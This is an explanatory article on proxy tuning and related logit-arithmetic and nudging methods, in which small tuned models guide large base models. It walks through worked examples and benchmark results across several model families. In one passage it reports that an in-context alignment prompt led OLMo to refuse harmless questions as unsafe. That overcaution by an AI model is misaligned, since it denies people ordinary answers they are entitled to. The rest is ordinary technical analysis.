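# Which benchmark categories improve under proxy tuning and logit-arithmetic guidance

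## How a small tuned model guides a large base model

Proxy tuning makes a large language model behave as though its developers had trained it further, without changing the model itself. Two much smaller models run alongside the large one, and the difference between their predictions shifts its choice of each next word. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and reported that, on average over five evaluation settings, it closed 88% of the performance gap between a 70-billion-parameter model and its further-trained version. The results varied widely across settings, partly because of the method's arithmetic.

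A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, an unnormalised score for how well that token would fit next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Decoding means picking a token using those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

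Developers usually build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has picked up many facts and skills, but it continues text rather than answering people, so it may follow a question with another question. Tuning is further training on a much smaller and more selective set of examples, which may teach the model to follow instructions, write code or do a single task. Proxy tuning is meant to match the directly tuned model, which is a large model whose own weights have been tuned this way.

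Direct tuning gets expensive as models grow. For their task-specific versions, Liu and colleagues needed four high-end graphics processors to tune models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 256 of Google's specialised chips to tune the 70-billion-parameter model. If a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders cannot tune them.

### One token, worked through

Proxy tuning needs a small base model and a tuned version of that same small model. The tuned version is the expert and the untuned one the anti-expert. At every step all three models read the text so far and produce logits, and the next token comes from

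next-token probabilities = softmax(large base + expert − anti-expert)

The logit offset is the expert's logits minus the anti-expert's. It measures how much tuning changed the small model's logit for each token at this point in the text.

Suppose the prompt is "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. "Canberra" is the correct answer, "Sydney" is a common mistake, and "What" would start another quiz question. The logits below are invented.

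| Next token | Large base | Expert | Anti-expert | Offset | Sum | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 4.0 | 25.9% | 86.7% |
| Sydney | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| What | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 70.5% | 1.6% |

Without guidance, the large base model would most likely write another question. The offset lowers the logit for "What" by four and raises the logits for both cities by one, so the guided model answers correctly. Because both cities rise equally, the large base model's preference for Canberra over Sydney stays at about seven to one. In this example, the small pair got the model to write an answer, but the choice of the correct city came from the large base model.

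In practice, the offset can itself favour the true answer. Liu and colleagues show the logits from Llama 2 models, which Meta released in 2023, for the question "Who really caused 9/11?" The 13-billion-parameter base model gave weight to both the truth and conspiracy theories. The small base model leaned towards the conspiracy theories and the small tuned model towards the truth, so the offset favoured the truth.

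The offset usually leaves the base model's top token unchanged. Liu and colleagues compared the guided model's top token with the base model's at each step and found that the two differed at 13.5% of tokens on maths problems, about 17% on open-ended instructions and 18% on truthfulness questions. The changes were most frequent at the start of a response, but guiding only the first few tokens had limited effect because the base model tended to return to endless repetition once the guidance stopped.

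### The small expert, corrected

Addition does not care about order, so the same sum has another grouping:

expert + (large base − small base)

In this form, the small tuned model is the starting point, and the term in brackets corrects for scale. In the Canberra example, the small tuned model alone would give "Sydney" a probability of 61%. Subtracting the small base model's logits from the large base model's gives +2.0 for "Canberra", −0.5 for "Sydney" and +1.0 for "What". Adding these differences to the small tuned model's logits gives 4.0, 2.0 and 0.0, the same sums as before.

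Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, give the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Their small tuned model responds with a place, as the user wanted, but has not learnt the right city. Their large base model favours correct facts but assigns probability to his year of birth, which the user didn't ask for. Combining the two models gives the right city.

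A larger base model can therefore help only where its predictions differ from the small base model's and the difference favours better tokens. If the two base models gave identical logits, the bracketed term would be zero, and the guided model would match the small expert while using several times the compute. The guided model should outperform the expert on questions that need facts or skills the large model has learned and the small one lacks, with little or no gain elsewhere.

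Guidance worked less well on code, where the guided large model scored below the 7-billion-parameter expert alone in three of four comparisons. The expert had already received extensive extra training on code, and Liu and colleagues suggest that generic pretraining at a larger scale does not help once a model has been specialised. In those three comparisons, the larger model's correction lowered the score, since a correction of zero would have left the expert's score unchanged.

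Mitchell and colleagues tested more directly what each model contributes. They combined pretraining at one scale with tuning at another, in both directions, for three model families and two sets of 256 prompts. A larger pretrained model mostly improved factual accuracy, and larger-scale tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Pairing a large base model with a small tuned one closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large tuned models. GPT-4 graded both qualities. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether a response contained any factual error. The researchers checked 30 of the disagreements by hand and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them, so the human labels may have been less accurate.

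In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's and searched for text with a large difference. The method requires no tuning, and "expert" has a different meaning there because it refers to the large model. In one example, the large model gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the subtraction strongly favoured it over repetitions of "Hawaii" and "Honolulu".

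The raw difference is misleading in two situations. The large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of about three in a billion, but the small model's probability was so much lower that the token's difference was higher than that of "1961". When both models were almost certain of the right token, as with the second half of "unicorn", the difference was close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore kept only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model.

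Proxy tuning includes the expert's own logits in the sum, which prevents the "unicorn" problem. The rare-token problem is still possible in principle. Mitchell and colleagues tried turning off the scale correction for tokens to which the small tuned model assigned low probability. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at the mildest setting but rose to about 0.35 at the two stronger ones, so the results give little support for this fix.

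### Tuning as an implicit reward

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, start from an identity that holds for any model: tuned logits = base logits + (tuned logits − base logits). Proxy tuning keeps the large model's base logits and uses the difference between a small tuned model's logits and a small base model's logits to stand in for the term in parentheses.

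Mitchell and colleagues reach the same rule from reinforcement learning, under the name emulated fine-tuning. They treat tuning as a search for the model that earns the highest average reward r(x, y) for answers y to prompts x, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has a known solution:

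tuned(y | x) = base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model reweights the base model's probabilities, scaling high-reward answers up and low-reward answers down.

The next step is to run this backwards. For any tuned model, however its developers trained it, one can choose the reward to be

r(x, y) = β · log[tuned(y | x) / base(y | x)]

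Put this into the solution and the base probabilities cancel, which leaves the tuned model exactly. The log-ratio is the implicit reward: what tuning taught the model to prefer, with everything from pretraining divided out. Mitchell and colleagues then take the ratio from the small pair and the base probabilities from the large model:

guided(y | x) ∝ large base(y | x) · expert(y | x) / anti-expert(y | x)

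Applying the rule at a single token and taking logarithms gives the proxy-tuning formula, because log-probabilities differ from logits only by a constant that does not affect the softmax. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the two methods as almost the same approach.

The derivation is exact for any tuned model, good or bad, until the small base model is replaced with a large one. The replacement works fully only if tuning would have changed the large model's log-probabilities in the same way as the small one's. This is an empirical assumption that the mathematics does not guarantee. Chijiwa and colleagues prove, for their own variant and under a bound on the reward, that moving a reward between two base models gives similar behaviour when the base models' predictions are close. This is only partly reassuring, since people use a larger base model precisely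 because its predictions are different.

Working token by token adds a further approximation. In the derivation, y is a whole answer, and Z(x) sums over every answer the model could write, which is too many to compute. Mitchell and colleagues instead normalise over the vocabulary at each step. This loses nothing with one model and its own tuned version. With a large base and a small pair, the exact rule would also weight each candidate token by the total reweighted probability of all the answers that begin with it, and the step-by-step rule drops that factor. A token therefore gets no advance boost for opening a passage that the small pair would strongly favour later on. The two rules give the same result for a one-token answer but could diverge over a long chain of reasoning. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same approximation for the same reason when it blends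 the logits of a tuned model and its starting point.

### Where the formula came from, and the strength of guidance

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula before proxy tuning, in *DExperts*, to control the tone of text from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. They described it as a product of experts, in which a token is probable only if the base model and the expert both assign it a high probability and the anti-expert does not. For the toxicity experiments, they further trained both small models, the expert on comments that no annotator had marked as toxic and the anti-expert on comments that at least half of the annotators had. Proxy tuning replaces the anti-expert with an untuned model.

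With GPT-2 Large as the base, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52% to about 13%, as scored by an automatic classifier. Helper models built on the smallest GPT-2 worked just as well. In a second experiment, the share of positive continuations to neutral prompts rose from 50% to 94%. Both results are improvements in tone, which a small model can clearly produce in a larger one.

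Researchers now use the term "logit arithmetic" for all methods that add or subtract several models' logits during decoding. Nudging is a related method in which a small tuned model supplies a word whenever the large base model is uncertain, without combining their logits. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, observe that earlier applications mostly targeted local attributes such as vocabulary and style. They apply the same formula to a harder task, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide a 32-billion-parameter model through long solutions that include backtracking and self-checking.

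DExperts also had a dial, α, which multiplies the offset:

large base + α · (expert − anti-expert)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives ordinary proxy tuning. Values above 1 exaggerate the changes tuning made to the small model. In the Canberra example, the chance of another quiz question is 16% at α = 0.5 and close to zero at α = 2. Canberra stays about seven times as likely as Sydney at every α because the offset is the same for both cities. In reward terms, α is an exponent on the tuned-to-untuned ratio, so raising it is like weakening the penalty for leaving the base model.

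The DExperts experiments set α to 2.0 for toxicity, a compromise between less toxic and more fluent text, and to 3.2 for sentiment. The main proxy-tuning experiments leave α at 1, so their scores were obtained without adjusting the method for each benchmark. However, Liu and colleagues found that changing α on truthfulness questions trades truthful answers against informative ones.

### Shared vocabularies and the cost of three models

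Adding logits makes sense only if the same position in each list stands for the same token, so all three models must share a vocabulary. They can still come from different families and receive different prompts. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave their chat-tuned expert its usual instruction format and the base models plain text. Two more recent methods relax the vocabulary requirement. Zhang and colleagues match each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary, a one-off step that let a guide from Alibaba's Qwen family steer models from Meta, Ai2 and LG. Hayase and colleagues convert every model to predict one byte at a time, which gives all of them the same small alphabet, and then use a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to guide an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

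The method also needs the large model's logits, and commercial services often expose only a few. When Liu and colleagues guided OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they could see only the top five log-probabilities and could not have the model continue a partial response, so they could test it only on multiple-choice questions with one-token answers.

Generating each token requires a pass through the large base model and both small helpers. When the three models ran one after another with 7-billion-parameter helpers, generation was about 2.4 times slower than with a directly tuned model at 13 billion parameters and about 1.5 times slower at 70 billion. The slowdown shrinks as the base model grows because the two helpers more than double the total parameter count at 13 billion but add only a fifth at 70 billion. In a pilot, running the three models in parallel brought the time close to that of a directly tuned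 model but required three processors instead of one.

Mitchell and colleagues let the small tuned model draft several tokens at once and had the two base models check the draft, which sped up sampling by nearly 2.5 times without changing the output. Chijiwa and colleagues trained a single reward model to replace the two small models, so only two models have to run.

### Four ways of scoring the result

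Liu and colleagues grade answers in four main ways, and each is sensitive to different things. Open-ended instructions have no single right answer, so a stronger language model judges the responses. Liu and colleagues used the 805 prompts of the AlpacaFarm benchmark and had GPT-4 compare each response to one from an older OpenAI model. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The judge reads the whole response, so tone, layout and length can all affect the verdict.

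TruthfulQA tests truthfulness with 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. In the open-ended version, two classifiers built on GPT-3 decide whether each answer is true and whether it is informative, and an answer must pass both. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks one of up to four options, and the grader reads the first character of the model's response.

Maths and code are verifiable, meaning that a fixed check determines whether a response is correct. For GSM, a set of arithmetic word problems, the grader compares the last number in the response with the answer. For code, it runs the program against test cases, and Liu and colleagues report the probability that at least one of ten attempts passes. Polite phrasing doesn't affect the score, but format matters somewhat, since a response that gives the right number and then adds a different one is marked wrong.

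Exact match is the strictest metric on the form of an answer. On TriviaQA, the response has to equal the reference answer or one of its listed aliases, so "Canberra" would pass but "The answer is Canberra" would fail. Liu and colleagues chose exact match to test whether the guided model had learnt to do a particular task in the style that task requires.

Prompting matters for all four. Liu and colleagues used zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked examples, in their instruction-tuning experiments because the Llama 2 chat models struggled to follow the format of the examples in few-shot prompts. The base models therefore had little indication of what kind of answer the grader expected, and some of their very low starting scores probably reflect this as much as missing ability.

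## Results with other model families and other ways of combining models

Most of the proxy-tuning scores from Liu and colleagues come from Llama 2 models. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) tested Llama 2, Google's Gemma 2 and Ai2's OLMo on eleven tasks with definite answers. They focused on nudging, another way to pair a small tuned model with a large base model, but also ran proxy tuning on all eleven tasks. Their scores help to show whether results also vary between categories outside Llama 2, and whether that variation comes from logit arithmetic or would appear with any such pairing.

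### How nudging works

Nudging relies on the finding that tuning mostly changes a model's token choices where the base model is uncertain. Fei and colleagues had directly tuned models write answers and checked how the matching base models ranked each token. They counted a position as affected by tuning if the tuned model's top token fell outside the base model's top three. The base model's top token had a probability below 50% at over 80% of the affected positions, but at only 11% of all positions.

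The algorithm runs in a loop. The large base model writes up to 16 tokens. The program finds the first token where the base model's top probability fell below a threshold, γ, then keeps the tokens before it and discards the rest. The small tuned model then reads the question and the answer so far, and drafts up to 16 more tokens. If the draft reaches the end of an answer, the program appends all of it and stops. Otherwise, it keeps only the draft's first word, and the base model continues from there.

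The program inserts whole words because the base model could turn a single token into a different word. On maths problems, the small Llama 2 model usually began with "Sure", which the base model then completed as "Surely", and the answers tended to be worse. Inserting whole words also lets the program combine models with different vocabularies.

Nudging does not intervene when the base model is confident, even if the base model is wrong. In the invented Canberra example, the base model gave "What", the start of another quiz question, a probability of 70.5%. That is well above the thresholds in the study, so nudging would let the base model write "What". Proxy tuning would still apply its offset there, as it does at every token.

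Fei and colleagues set the threshold γ at 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other two families because these values gave the best results. Scores on three of the tasks were fairly stable for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, so picking the best values probably gave nudging only a small advantage.

### Eleven tasks in three model families

The large base models were Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, and the small tuned models had 7, 2 and 1 billion parameters respectively. Each task used up to 1,000 questions and a zero-shot prompt that asked for the reasoning steps.

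Three tasks were arithmetic word problems: GSM8K (called "GSM" in the proxy-tuning experiments), SVAMP and MultiArith. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Five tasks tested commonsense reasoning, including ARC-Challenge (science questions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions). The last two were symbolic puzzles: Coin Flip, which asks which side of a coin faces up after several people flip it or leave it alone, and Last Letter Concatenation, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together. For maths, the grader took the last number in the response as the answer. For everything else, GPT-4o compared the final answer with the correct one and ignored the reasoning.

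The table averages the scores within each category. Gap closed is the nudged score minus the base score, divided by the directly tuned score minus the base score.

| Family | Category | Large base | Small tuned | Nudged | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Maths | 8.7 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 58.8 | 103% |
| Llama 2 | MMLU | 26.6 | 40.9 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 100% |
| Llama 2 | Commonsense | 54.0 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 64.1 | 64% |
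| Llama 2 | Symbolic | 24.5 | 26.2 | 48.1 | 34.8 | 229% |
| Gemma 2 | Maths | 7.3 | 76.1 | 81.3 | 90.5 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 | MMLU | 17.7 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 75.1 | 86% |
| Gemma 2 | Commonsense | 16.4 | 57.7 | 66.8 | 75.8 | 85% |
| Gemma 2 | Symbolic | 7.2 | 19.3 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 145% |
| OLMo | Maths | 23.5 | 18.9 | 42.0 | 23.2 | no gap |
| OLMo | MMLU | 22.5 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 49.8 | 69% |
| OLMo | Commonsense | 40.5 | 41.3 | 46.9 | 53.4 | 49% |
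| OLMo | Symbolic | 11.2 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.5 | 110% |

Across all eleven tasks, nudging closed 105% of the gap for Llama 2, 93% for Gemma 2 and 116% for OLMo. These figures are inflated because many of the base scores are too low to reflect what the base model can do.

Gemma-2-27b is the clearest case. It scored 17.7% on MMLU, where random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and 7.6% on Coin Flip, where guessing would score 50%, so it must often have failed to give an answer the grader could accept. In one sample response, to a problem about sharing cherries, it listed eight steps, correctly worked out how many cherries one of the boys had, and stopped before reaching the answer. In its sample responses, Llama-2-70b instead gives an answer and then adds new problems of its own, so the last number belongs to the wrong problem.

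Because the baseline is so low, almost anything that produces a clear answer will close most of the gap. On maths, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma expert would have closed 83% of it on its own. Guiding the 27-billion-parameter model raised that to 89%, a gain of only five points over the expert.

The measure is also misleading when direct tuning makes a model worse. Llama-2-70b scored 78.3% on ARC-Challenge before tuning and 77.6% after it, and nudging lowered the score further, to 75.9%. The formula gives a gap closed of 343% for this loss. On Coin Flip, nudging raised the same base model from 47.7% to 57.4%, but direct tuning had lowered it to 38.3%, so the formula gives −103% even though nudging helped. The large tuned Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models tended to answer that the coin had a 50% chance of landing either way, which explains much of why the gap closed exceeds 100% on symbolic puzzles.

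OLMo's maths scores have the same problem, since the directly tuned model did slightly worse than its base. Nudging still raised the MultiArith score from 35.0% to 71.1%, about twice the score of any of the three OLMo models alone. Fei and colleagues credit this to separating what pretraining and tuning contribute. Nudging may also help because its answers stop where the small tuned model would stop, which makes the last number more likely to be the right one. The scores alone aren't enough to tell how much each explanation accounts for.

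### Proxy tuning and averaging on the same tasks

Fei and colleagues compared nudging with proxy tuning and average ensembling, which takes the mean of the large base model's and the small tuned model's probabilities for each token. Averaging is weak at removing an unwanted continuation. In the Canberra example, the small tuned model gave "What" a probability of 2%, but averaging that with the base model's 70.5% gives 36%, still higher than the probability of either city. Proxy tuning reduced the probability of "What" to 1.6%.

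This comparison used 200 questions per task to save computation. Nudging averaged 58.0% for Llama 2, 70.9% for Gemma 2 and 42.0% for OLMo. In the same order, proxy tuning averaged 53.2%, 61.2% and 36.3%, and the averaging method scored 48.0%, 65.9% and 36.9%. The category averages vary much more. The last column below is approximate because it takes the base and directly tuned scores from the larger samples.

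| Family | Category | Averaging | Proxy tuning | Nudging | Gap closed by proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Maths | 50.7 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 96% |
| Llama 2 | MMLU | 46.0 | 53.0 | 63.5 | 86% |
| Llama 2 | Commonsense | 54.8 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 47% |
| Llama 2 | Symbolic | 27.9 | 33.9 | 47.4 | 91% |
| Gemma 2 | Maths | 83.9 | 85.4 | 82.1 | 94% |
| Gemma 2 | MMLU | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 82% |
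| Gemma 2 | Commonsense | 65.8 | 58.9 | 67.2 | 72% |
| Gemma 2 | Symbolic | 42.2 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 54% |
| OLMo | Maths | 33.6 | 28.9 | 43.5 | no gap |
| OLMo | MMLU | 31.5 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 42% |
| OLMo | Commonsense | 45.3 | 44.5 | 48.0 | 31% |
| OLMo | Symbolic | 23.8 | 28.3 | 24.8 | 152% |

For Llama 2 and Gemma 2, proxy tuning closed most of the gap on maths, somewhat less on MMLU and less again on commonsense questions. On Gemma 2 maths, proxy tuning scored 85.4%, the best of the three methods and about nine points above the small tuned model alone. On Gemma 2 commonsense questions, it beat the small tuned model by only about one point, so the large base model added almost nothing.

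Maths may transfer well because tuning changes small and large models in similar ways there. At positions affected by tuning, Fei and colleagues checked how often the large tuned model's top token was among the small tuned model's top three. The share was 83% on GSM8K and 65% on MMLU for Llama 2, and 88% and 58% for Gemma 2. For OLMo it was only 38% and 43%, and proxy tuning also closed much less of OLMo's MMLU gap. Proxy tuning assumes this similarity, so the figures are at least consistent with its uneven results.

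Nudging's lead over proxy tuning depends heavily on a few tasks. For Gemma 2, nudging's average is 9.7 points higher, but the lead falls to 4.6 points without the Last Letter Concatenation puzzle, where nudging scored 86.0% and proxy tuning 25.3%. For OLMo, about 70% of the lead comes from maths. With 200 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so many of the differences on single tasks could be due to chance.

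The comparison also used a restricted version of proxy tuning. Fei and colleagues took the 100 most probable tokens from each of the three models and considered only those that appeared in all three lists. This can exclude tokens that tuning strongly favours, which have the largest offsets, because the small base model may not rank them in its top 100. It also excludes the rare nonsense tokens that can distort logit arithmetic. The comparison has no scores with the full vocabulary, so the effect of the restriction is unknown. The averages are therefore weak evidence that nudging is better than proxy tuning as Liu and colleagues ran it.

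The speed comparison favours nudging for a similar reason. On 100 maths problems, nudging took 286 seconds and proxy tuning took 5,330. But every request had to process the whole text again, and proxy tuning makes three requests per token. The slowdown from proxy tuning was far smaller when Liu and colleagues ran the models directly. A more efficient version of nudging ran at 87% of the speed of the 70-billion-parameter base model alone.

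Averaging can help when the models have different strengths. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte probabilities of three base models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The combination scored higher than the best single model on five of seven tasks, though two of those leads were within the margin of error. On Jeopardy questions, it scored 34.7%, against 32.7% for the best of the three. None of the models had been instruction-tuned, so the gains came from combining what they had learned in pretraining.

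### A prompt in place of the small model

If much of the gap comes from base models failing to give a clear answer, a better prompt might close it without a second model. Fei and colleagues tested this with in-context alignment, in which the prompt contains general instructions and three sample exchanges with a helpful assistant. They used the same prompt for every task.

It raised Gemma-2-27b from 6.7% to 70.2% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 70.4% on MMLU. On MMLU, the prompt alone closed 92% of the gap, more than nudging did. Llama-2-70b scored 63.9% on MMLU with the prompt, and 57.4% with either nudging or direct tuning. The base models therefore had most of the knowledge these questions require, but the zero-shot prompt had not brought it out.

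Nudging's contribution looks much smaller when measured from the prompted base model. On Gemma 2 maths, the prompted model averaged 77.1%, nudging 81.3% and the directly tuned model 90.5%. Nudging therefore closes 31% of the gap between the prompted and tuned models, compared with 89% when measured from the original baseline.

The prompt did much worse on some other tasks. Across the eleven tasks, Llama 2 averaged 57.9% with nudging and about ten points less with the prompt. (The summary gives the prompted average as 47.6%, but the individual scores average 46.6%.) More than 60% of that gap comes from the two symbolic puzzles, including Coin Flip, where the model scored 9.2% with the prompt and 57.4% with nudging. The prompt also led OLMo to refuse harmless questions as unsafe, and its average fell from 28.9% without the prompt to 16.2%.

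On open-ended instructions, the ranking reversed for Llama 2 and Gemma 2. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. With Llama 2, in-context alignment averaged 4.39 and nudging 4.24. The gap was smaller with Gemma 2 (4.45 for in-context alignment and 4.41 for nudging), and with OLMo nudging scored slightly higher (3.28 to 3.25). In-context alignment gave far fewer correct answers on tasks with a fixed answer key, so a high judged score is poor evidence that a method will also do well on those tasks.

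### What each model contributes

With Nudging, the small tuned model generated about 10% of the tokens in most cases, and about 5% for Gemma 2. Most of these were formatting or transitions, such as "Great", "Here" or the "1." that begins a list. The base model generated most of the facts and reasoning.

The inserted words could still affect correctness. In one GSM8K problem, 43 children try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Llama-2-70b on its own immediately gave a wrong answer for how many didn't make it. With a few inserted words, including "So, let's", it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17. The small model changed the form of the response, which let the large model calculate before answering.

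On Last Letter Concatenation, Gemma-2-27b scored 6.7%, the small tuned model 4.7% and the two together 86.0%. These scores suggest that here too the large model could do most of the task but needed the small model's help to set out its answer.

Fei and colleagues then varied the size of each Gemma 2 model in turn and tested the results on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. A larger tuned model was no better at nudging than the smallest one, while a larger base model improved scores substantially. They conclude that the core abilities come from pretraining and that tuning adds little to them.

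Their experiments across families complicate this conclusion. They nudged Gemma-2-27b with small tuned models from other families:

| Small tuned model | GSM8K alone | GSM8K when nudging | MMLU alone | MMLU when nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

MMLU scores hardly depend on which small model guides the large one. GSM8K scores differ by more than 30 points between small models, in the same order as the small models' own maths scores. Performance on factual questions seems to depend mainly on the large base model, while performance on maths also depends on the small one. This may be because some small models reason better or because they set out solutions better, but three small models are too few to tell.

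Llama 3 was the main exception to nudging's success. The 8-billion-parameter tuned model averaged 76.7% on the three maths tasks by itself, but using it to nudge the 70-billion-parameter base model gave only 72.0%. The small model alone was therefore more accurate, with much less computation. The nudged result still counts as closing 67% of the gap because the base model scored just 49.5%. On MMLU, nudging beat the small model by 1.3 points. Fei and colleagues attribute the losses to Llama 3's extensive tuning in maths, code and reasoning, which gave the small model abilities that the large base model lacked. Proxy tuning had the same difficulty with its specialised code expert.

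The Llama 3 results also show how sensitive these scores can be to format. The directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 2.7% on Last Letter Concatenation because it wrote the letters in capitals. Ignoring case raised its score to 94%.

Nudging can also disrupt a response that the base model gets partly right. When asked to praise the user in a sentence whose words all begin with Y, Llama-2-70b produced a repetitive string of suitable words. With nudging, it no longer followed the constraint and wrote "You are a helpful assistant." OLMo's base model was uncertain at every token, so the small tuned model wrote the whole response and also failed.

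### Proxy tuning one byte at a time

Hayase and colleagues tested their byte-level pairing, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 guided by two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 base | OLMo 2 expert | Guided Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (judge-scored instructions) | 0.88 ± 0.18 | 33.5 ± 0.9 | 33.5 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 55.3 ± 2.6 | 51.9 ± 2.7 | 76.6 ± 2.2 |
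| MMLU (knowledge) | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 35.2 ± 0.8 | 59.5 ± 0.8 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge responses and corrects for their length. Guidance raised the base model's win rate from under 1% to 33.5%, which only tied the expert's score even though the base model was eight times larger. Hayase and colleagues describe the guided model as consistently better than the expert, which this result does not support.

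On GSM8K, the guided model scored about 25 points above the expert and 21 above the base model. The prompt included five worked examples that showed the base model what an answer should look like, so its 55.3% is a much more credible baseline than the single-digit scores of Llama 2 and Gemma 2, and better formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The guided model seems to have combined abilities from the expert and the base model, although the experiment doesn't isolate which abilities came from the expert.

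The 32-point gain over the base model is hard to interpret because the MMLU prompt had no worked examples and the base model scored 27.8%, close to chance. The 24-point gain over the expert is more informative. The expert had already learned to follow instructions, so this gain suggests that the larger model's knowledge improved the guided answers.

This comparison did not include a directly tuned Llama 3.1, so gap closed cannot be calculated for any of the three benchmarks. The pattern still fits the division Mitchell and colleagues found between factual accuracy and helpfulness.

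### Adjusting the strength of guidance

*ProxyThinker* (2025) tested different values of α, the multiplier on the offset, on visual reasoning problems, using a 7-billion-parameter expert to guide a larger base model. Every value from 0.1 to 1.0 could improve noticeably on the base model. The best value scored 40.3% on MathVision and 57.2% on MathVerse, two sets of maths problems with images, compared with 39.2% and 55.1% in the main results. These scores matched a directly tuned 32-billion-parameter model. The gains of one or two points over the main results are probably optimistic, because the best α was chosen using the same benchmark scores.

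As α approached 1.5, the guided model's scores moved towards those of the small expert. This is consistent with strong guidance outweighing the large model's contribution, but the formula doesn't guarantee that scores will move this way. At a very large α, the offset alone determines the next token, and the token with the largest offset may not be the expert's first choice.

A single α also applies the same weighting to every input. In *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026) instead used a small network to predict separate weights for the large base model, the expert and the anti-expert from each image in a captioning task. Their experiments covered ten vision-language models and four main datasets, two of them medical.

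The scores below are averages over the ten models. CIDEr measures how much a caption's wording overlaps with reference captions, giving more credit for distinctive phrases. BERTScore estimates the caption's similarity in meaning to them.

| Dataset | CIDEr: fine-tuned | CIDEr: plain proxy tuning | CIDEr: adaptive weights | BERTScore: fine-tuned | BERTScore: plain proxy tuning | BERTScore: adaptive weights |
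|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCOv2 (medical images) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| IU-Xray (chest X-rays) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Flickr30k (everyday scenes) | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| TextCaps (images with text) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Plain proxy tuning scored well below fine-tuning on every dataset. Its CIDEr scores were only 20 to 25% of the fine-tuned scores on the medical datasets, and 64 to 70% on the other two. Its BERTScores were slightly closer to the fine-tuned scores on the medical datasets, at 75 to 77%, than on the other two, at 70 to 71%. The medical CIDEr scores are so close to zero that rounding alone could change those ratios considerably. The table doesn't include scores for the untuned models, so it doesn't show how much of the gap plain proxy tuning closed, or whether it helped at all.

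Adaptive weights scored slightly higher than fine-tuning on all four datasets. Azim and colleagues also optimised the weights separately for each test image. This required the image's reference caption, so it is useful for exploring the method's limits, but users could not run it on new images.

They also removed one model at a time on Flickr30k and readjusted the remaining weights. Removing the large base model lowered BLEU-4, another measure of overlapping wording, from 0.32 to 0.19, and the captions often became fragmented or ungrammatical. Removing the expert lowered SPICE, which compares the objects and relationships in the captions, from 0.26 to 0.21. So in this task the large model supplied much of the fluency as well as general knowledge.

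Two features of the study call for caution. The weight predictor is trained to give each model a weight proportional to the quality of that model's captions. This makes sense for the base model and the expert, but the method subtracts the anti-expert's logits, so the better the anti-expert describes an image, the more strongly the method pushes away from its predictions. The reported running times are also surprising, because plain proxy tuning took 1.06 seconds per image with one model and fine-tuning took 1.05, although proxy tuning has to run three models at every step.

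## Open-ended instructions scored by a language-model judge

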